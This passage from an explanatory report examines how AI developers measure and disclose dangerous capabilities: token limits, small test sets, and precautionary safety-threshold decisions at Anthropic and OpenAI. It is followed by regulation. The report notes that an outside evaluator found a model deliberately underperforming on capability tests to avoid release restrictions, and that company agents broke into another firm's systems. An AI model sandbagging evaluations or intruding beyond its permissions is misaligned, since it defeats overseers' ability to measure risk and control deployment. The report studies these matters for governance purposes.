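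AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token limit adds the same number of percentage points, the model would pass a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. A developer that made 1,000 independent attempts with 2 million tokens each would report a success rate of 5%, with an interval from about 3.6% to 6.4%. That interval is correct for the 2-million-token limit, but it doesn't account for the 25 points the model might gain with 50 million.

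A real attacker can use more tokens than the test allowed. In simulated attacks on networks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

Comparing a new model with an older one on the same tasks reduces noise because, as METR notes, their results are correlated. But it doesn't remove the bias from limiting tokens. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a developer that keeps last year's token limit to make its results comparable will understate the new model's capabilities by more than it understated the old one's.

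Evaluators can easily report how often a model hit its token limit on the tasks it failed, and a high rate is a warning sign of weak elicitation. In tests on the hacking benchmark Cybench, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model hit its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed, and another on 19%. The first model's failures are much weaker evidence about its ability.

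Strong elicitation can also overstate a danger. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told after each try whether its answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it was not told. Instant feedback is realistic for hacking, because someone breaking into a computer sees at once whether an attempt has worked. A novice following a chatbot's instructions for making a biological virus may not find out for weeks. A developer that tested for both dangers with instant feedback might impose safeguards that the biological risk did not justify.

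### What developers disclose

A reader who sees only a score of 45% cannot tell whether the model solved 9 tasks out of 20 or 180 out of 400. The 95% interval is about 26% to 66% in the first case and 40% to 50% in the second. The reader also needs to know the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts and whether safeguards made the model refuse.

McCaslin and colleagues include all of this in their standard, except that they ask for a description of the elicitation methods instead of specific limits. They wrote it because developers' reports often left out basic details of method, and readers often could not tell whether a low score reflected the model's ability or weak elicitation. One of their examples is OpenAI's report on o3, which used a public biology test but changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic, which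 is a good reason, but the change also makes the score hard to compare with other results.

In March 2026, AISI wrote that some organizations reported their token and time limits but that the practice was not yet consistent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models, found systematic gaps in reporting. Most of those results are probably ordinary benchmark scores, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests. Developers also have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because they could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body, such as AISI, and publishing a statement from that body.

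### Cost, scarce tasks and haste

Small test sets and weak elicitation have many innocent causes. Computing cost is one, although it is a weak excuse for a large company. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, running 20 tasks once would cost $200, and running 400 tasks five times each would cost $20,000.

Long tasks are a bigger obstacle. Even after enlarging its set, METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes a person 12 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks so that it knows how long they take. If three people each tried 100 eight-hour tasks, the total would be 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Models cannot yet make up the shortage, since METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

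Evaluators also openly choose weak setups. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold in its May 2026 estimates, and said that both led it to underestimate what the models could do. It explained that without the limit, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. McCaslin and colleagues also note that several teams often carry out and review the tests under intense time pressure before a commercial release, which makes errors more likely.

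None of these measurements shows a developer choosing a small test or a weak setup to stay below a threshold. The closest evidence concerns reporting. McCaslin and colleagues cite developers publishing results only for models with safeguards, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. They also cite companies that tested several versions of a model to get a better score on general benchmarks. They say similar problems might arise in future safety tests, and point to Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a precedent.

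Developers want high scores on general benchmarks, so their setups for those tests could help show whether weak elicitation on threshold tests is intentional. A researcher could compare the token limits, reasoning settings and number of attempts behind a model's advertised scores with those the company used in its threshold tests of the same model. If the advertised scores regularly came from the stronger setup, lack of skill would be an unlikely explanation. The company might still have a good reason, such as long threshold tasks that cost far more to run, but it would need to explain why the setups differed.

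## AI thresholds treated as crossed when danger cannot be ruled out

A small or weak test helps a developer only if doubt about the result counts in its favor. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times counted doubt against themselves, applying the safeguards for a capability threshold to models not shown to have reached it because they could not rule out that the models had. This is a proof-of-conformity rule, like one that requires a supplier to prove that its shafts are within tolerance. But the customer has agreed to the supplier's tolerances, whereas an AI developer writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides when the proof is good enough.

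### Biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic's 2025 policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. Level 3 guards against users getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic had to apply a higher level if a model reached the threshold for that level, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

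Anthropic applied Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it released the model in May 2025, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Opus 4 did clearly better on important tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had judged not to need Level 3, so Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for Opus 4. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model to be below the threshold.

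The protections included classifiers that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. They also included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights. Anthropic described the extra computing required as moderate and acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions.

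In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the "High" level in biology means a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

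The tests were small. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, asked the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would do that well about 5% of the time. The experts thought the agent would most help people who already had laboratory experience, and noted that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. None of these tests measured what a novice could do in a laboratory, and OpenAI regarded its results as a lower bound because better elicitation might reveal more capability.

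OpenAI acted because earlier models were already close to the High level and each new one was a little better. Comparing a model only with its predecessor can miss such a trend. If a test can only detect gains of at least 10 points and each model gains 5, four successive models can gain a total of 20 points without any looking significantly better than the last.

The High designation led OpenAI to monitor all of the agent's traffic in two stages, ban users who sought help with biological weapons, and train the model never to give detailed, actionable help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second-stage monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous, though the latter figure would differ on ordinary traffic. OpenAI was also building a program to give vetted biodefense and life science customers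 a less restricted version.

### Hacking: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The company had three tests linked to the skills such attacks need: hacking competition problems, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), passing all three is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High without being certain that it had reached that level.

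These pass marks work like the screening test for veterinary drug residues, which sends doubtful samples for confirmation, but in this case OpenAI applied the safeguards without waiting for confirmation. The evidence that the model had crossed the threshold was thin in places. On the web application test, which measures consistency, it scored 90% and its predecessor scored 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. The model also solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's harder test of multi-stage attacks. A developer that acted only on proof of danger could have cited that result and left the model below High.

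Two scoring choices also treated the model as more capable when there was doubt. In the network test, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and it passed 12 of the 15 scenarios. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario 56% of the time. In the biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it checks the thresholds, so a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30 would score 80% rather than 50%. US emissions trading similarly fills gaps in a plant's data with high values.

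The safeguards sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and required users who often did risky security work to verify their identity. The label did not show how uncertain OpenAI was. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the model was the first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

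On 7 August 2026 OpenAI faced the same question about the next level up, "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

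OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, after 25 days of doubt. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. By OpenAI's own assessment, the precaution in August was justified.

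The burden was larger than in the earlier cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and many paused research tasks. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the threshold and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It released Astra on 3 September, giving a small group of testers its advanced hacking abilities first.

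### Thresholds judged not reached

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) determined that the model was below the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

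Anthropic therefore did part of what crossing the threshold would have required, without declaring it crossed. This is a sensible response to growing doubt, because the obligations increase before anyone is sure. But deciding whether a model is "clearly" more capable than Opus 4.5 also takes judgment, and a report does not restrict what the model may do.

OpenAI ruled out the High level in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex. That level requires the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. OpenAI used two tests, one of which had only 20 problems. The model scored slightly below its predecessor on that test and about the same on the other, so the conclusion is plausible. However, the model's system card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the model sometimes deliberately underperforming on capability questions in fields such as biology and chemistry. In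 some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. Deliberate underperformance, like weak elicitation, makes a model score below its true ability.

### Why a poor test becomes expensive

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on computing for a model that uses tools, and monitoring the model adds 20%, or $10 million. Better tests would cost $1 million. If the developer has to monitor the model until the dangerous ability is ruled out, the tests are worth buying when they have more than a 10% chance of ruling it out. If it has to monitor only after someone proves the ability, the tests cost $1 million and can only lead to another $10 million in costs, so the developer saves money by not running them.

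A developer that expects its model to fail gains little from better testing, and may apply the safeguards and stop measuring. Better testing is also less useful to a developer once the safeguards exist. OpenAI had already built biology monitors for ChatGPT agent, so extending them to the next model presumably cost less than building them had, and less than a laboratory trial large enough to settle whether that model had crossed the threshold.

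As with any rule that requires proof of conformity, someone also has to check for understated uncertainty, including cases where a developer treats its own setup as the best possible way to elicit a model's capabilities.

### How the policies word the burden

For some thresholds, Anthropic's policy was stricter about doubt in 2025 than it is now. The next table compares the company's summary of the earlier rule with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July.

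| Threshold | Condition for crossing it | Does doubt trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 policy | The model has reached the threshold, or Anthropic has not determined that it is sufficiently far below | Yes |
| 2026, sabotage by AI systems | It is "plausible" that widely trusted AI systems could commit sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe | Yes |
| 2026, automated research | Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons likely tied to automation | Mostly no |
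| 2026, chemical and biological weapons | AI systems have the ability to help in specified ways | Not stated |

For automated research, the current wording resembles the subtraction rule, because the threshold counts as crossed only once the company finds that it has been. The second part of the condition is looser, since automation need only be a "plausible" main cause of the acceleration.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the 2026 policy puts the burden back on developers, who should make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It does commit to its own plans, such as keeping protections at least as strong as Level 3 for weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when it released Opus 4, committed the company not to train or deploy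 models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that the original policy required a pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. That is a serious concern, but it means a release no longer stops automatically when the developer fails to make the strong argument.

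OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex present the treatment of doubt as a choice, describing the company as "taking a precautionary approach". Its framework then calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards barely specify how sure the company must be that they work. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

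### What remains in the developer's hands

A developer can avoid the burden by changing which dangers it has to rule out. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. After that, doubt about a model's ability to manipulate people could not trigger the framework's safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise.

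Anthropic has also redrawn thresholds. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. The July 2026 policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons instead covers only models that can functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. A model could greatly speed up a program without replacing the specialists, so some models might cross the first threshold but not the second. Anthropic said its May 2026 revision made the threshold better match the danger it was worried about. That may be true, and thresholds written before anyone had seen the models will need correcting. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat, particularly when it has become difficult to rule out that a model crosses the old threshold.

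The precautionary label can also become routine. In August 2025 OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5 as it had about ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence. Six months later it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". It was still running four biology tests, but these consist of questions about laboratory work, and more of them would not show whether a novice can do the work. If the label stays in place indefinitely, the doubt adds little to the company's burden, and the public never learns whether the danger was real.

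Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the developer has applied the safeguards it promised. A critic wrote in *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of that release, that OpenAI's standard for High security was so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo tested what the models could do, not whether the company could prevent theft.

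### The EU code and what authorities can enforce

Governments have begun to turn company policies into legal duties. GovAI notes that these policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI.

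The EU code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, asks developers to define risk tiers in advance and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that fail.

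The code gives no number for the margin. Suppose a tier starts at a 50% success rate, a model scores 42%, and better elicitation has typically added 15 points to earlier models' scores. The model falls in the tier with a margin of 15 points but not with a margin of 5. The code lists weak elicitation as something to allow for, which supports the larger margin, but the developer makes the first decision.

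The code also requires rigorous tests, with elicitation that matches what a realistic attacker could do and minimizes the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Developers must normally use independent outside evaluators. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, they must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty, which makes it harder to call the risk acceptable.

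The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It uses these powers to enforce the act, not the code, and neither document sets a minimum number of tasks or a required confidence level. If a company ruled out a danger with 20 tasks, the Commission would have to argue that the evaluation was inadequate, because there is no required number of tasks to cite.

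California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law largely enforces whatever burden of proof the company has set for itself. A developer that promises safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger takes on more legal risk than one that promises them only after determining that the danger exists. The first developer can reduce its risk by rewriting the promise, but it has to publish the change and its reasons.

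Most outside checks still happen only when the developer invites them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. Reviewing the full reasoning behind a "ruled out" verdict would be more useful than another set of test scores, because most of the judgment is in that reasoning.

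### Safeguards on harmless models

The main objection to precaution is that it restricts models that may be harmless. The trial by Hong and colleagues, run in the same summer that OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent High, found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 AI models. A biologist whose vaccine question was blocked by a monitor could reasonably ask what danger the block was meant to prevent.

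But that trial was too small to show that the models were harmless. Fortune (2025) quoted a defender of OpenAI's decision who could not say for sure that the model was dangerous but thought it "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards.

Whether a threshold should be treated as crossed when danger cannot be ruled out depends on how the expected harm compares with the cost of safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million a year, and a model over the threshold without them adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the safeguards prevent half of it, they are worth their cost whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 20%. If the added chance of disaster is only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and the safeguards are not worth their cost even for a model that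 is certainly over the threshold. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but requiring 95% certainty before acting would make sense only if the expected harm were modest or the safeguards very expensive.

Precaution is harder to defend in cybersecurity because it also blocks people who repair software. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt defensive security work and even unrelated tasks. Each false alarm may leave a software flaw unfixed for longer. OpenAI planned to extend access to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue, which would reduce these delays for the people it admits but would not help a small software project that it has not vetted.
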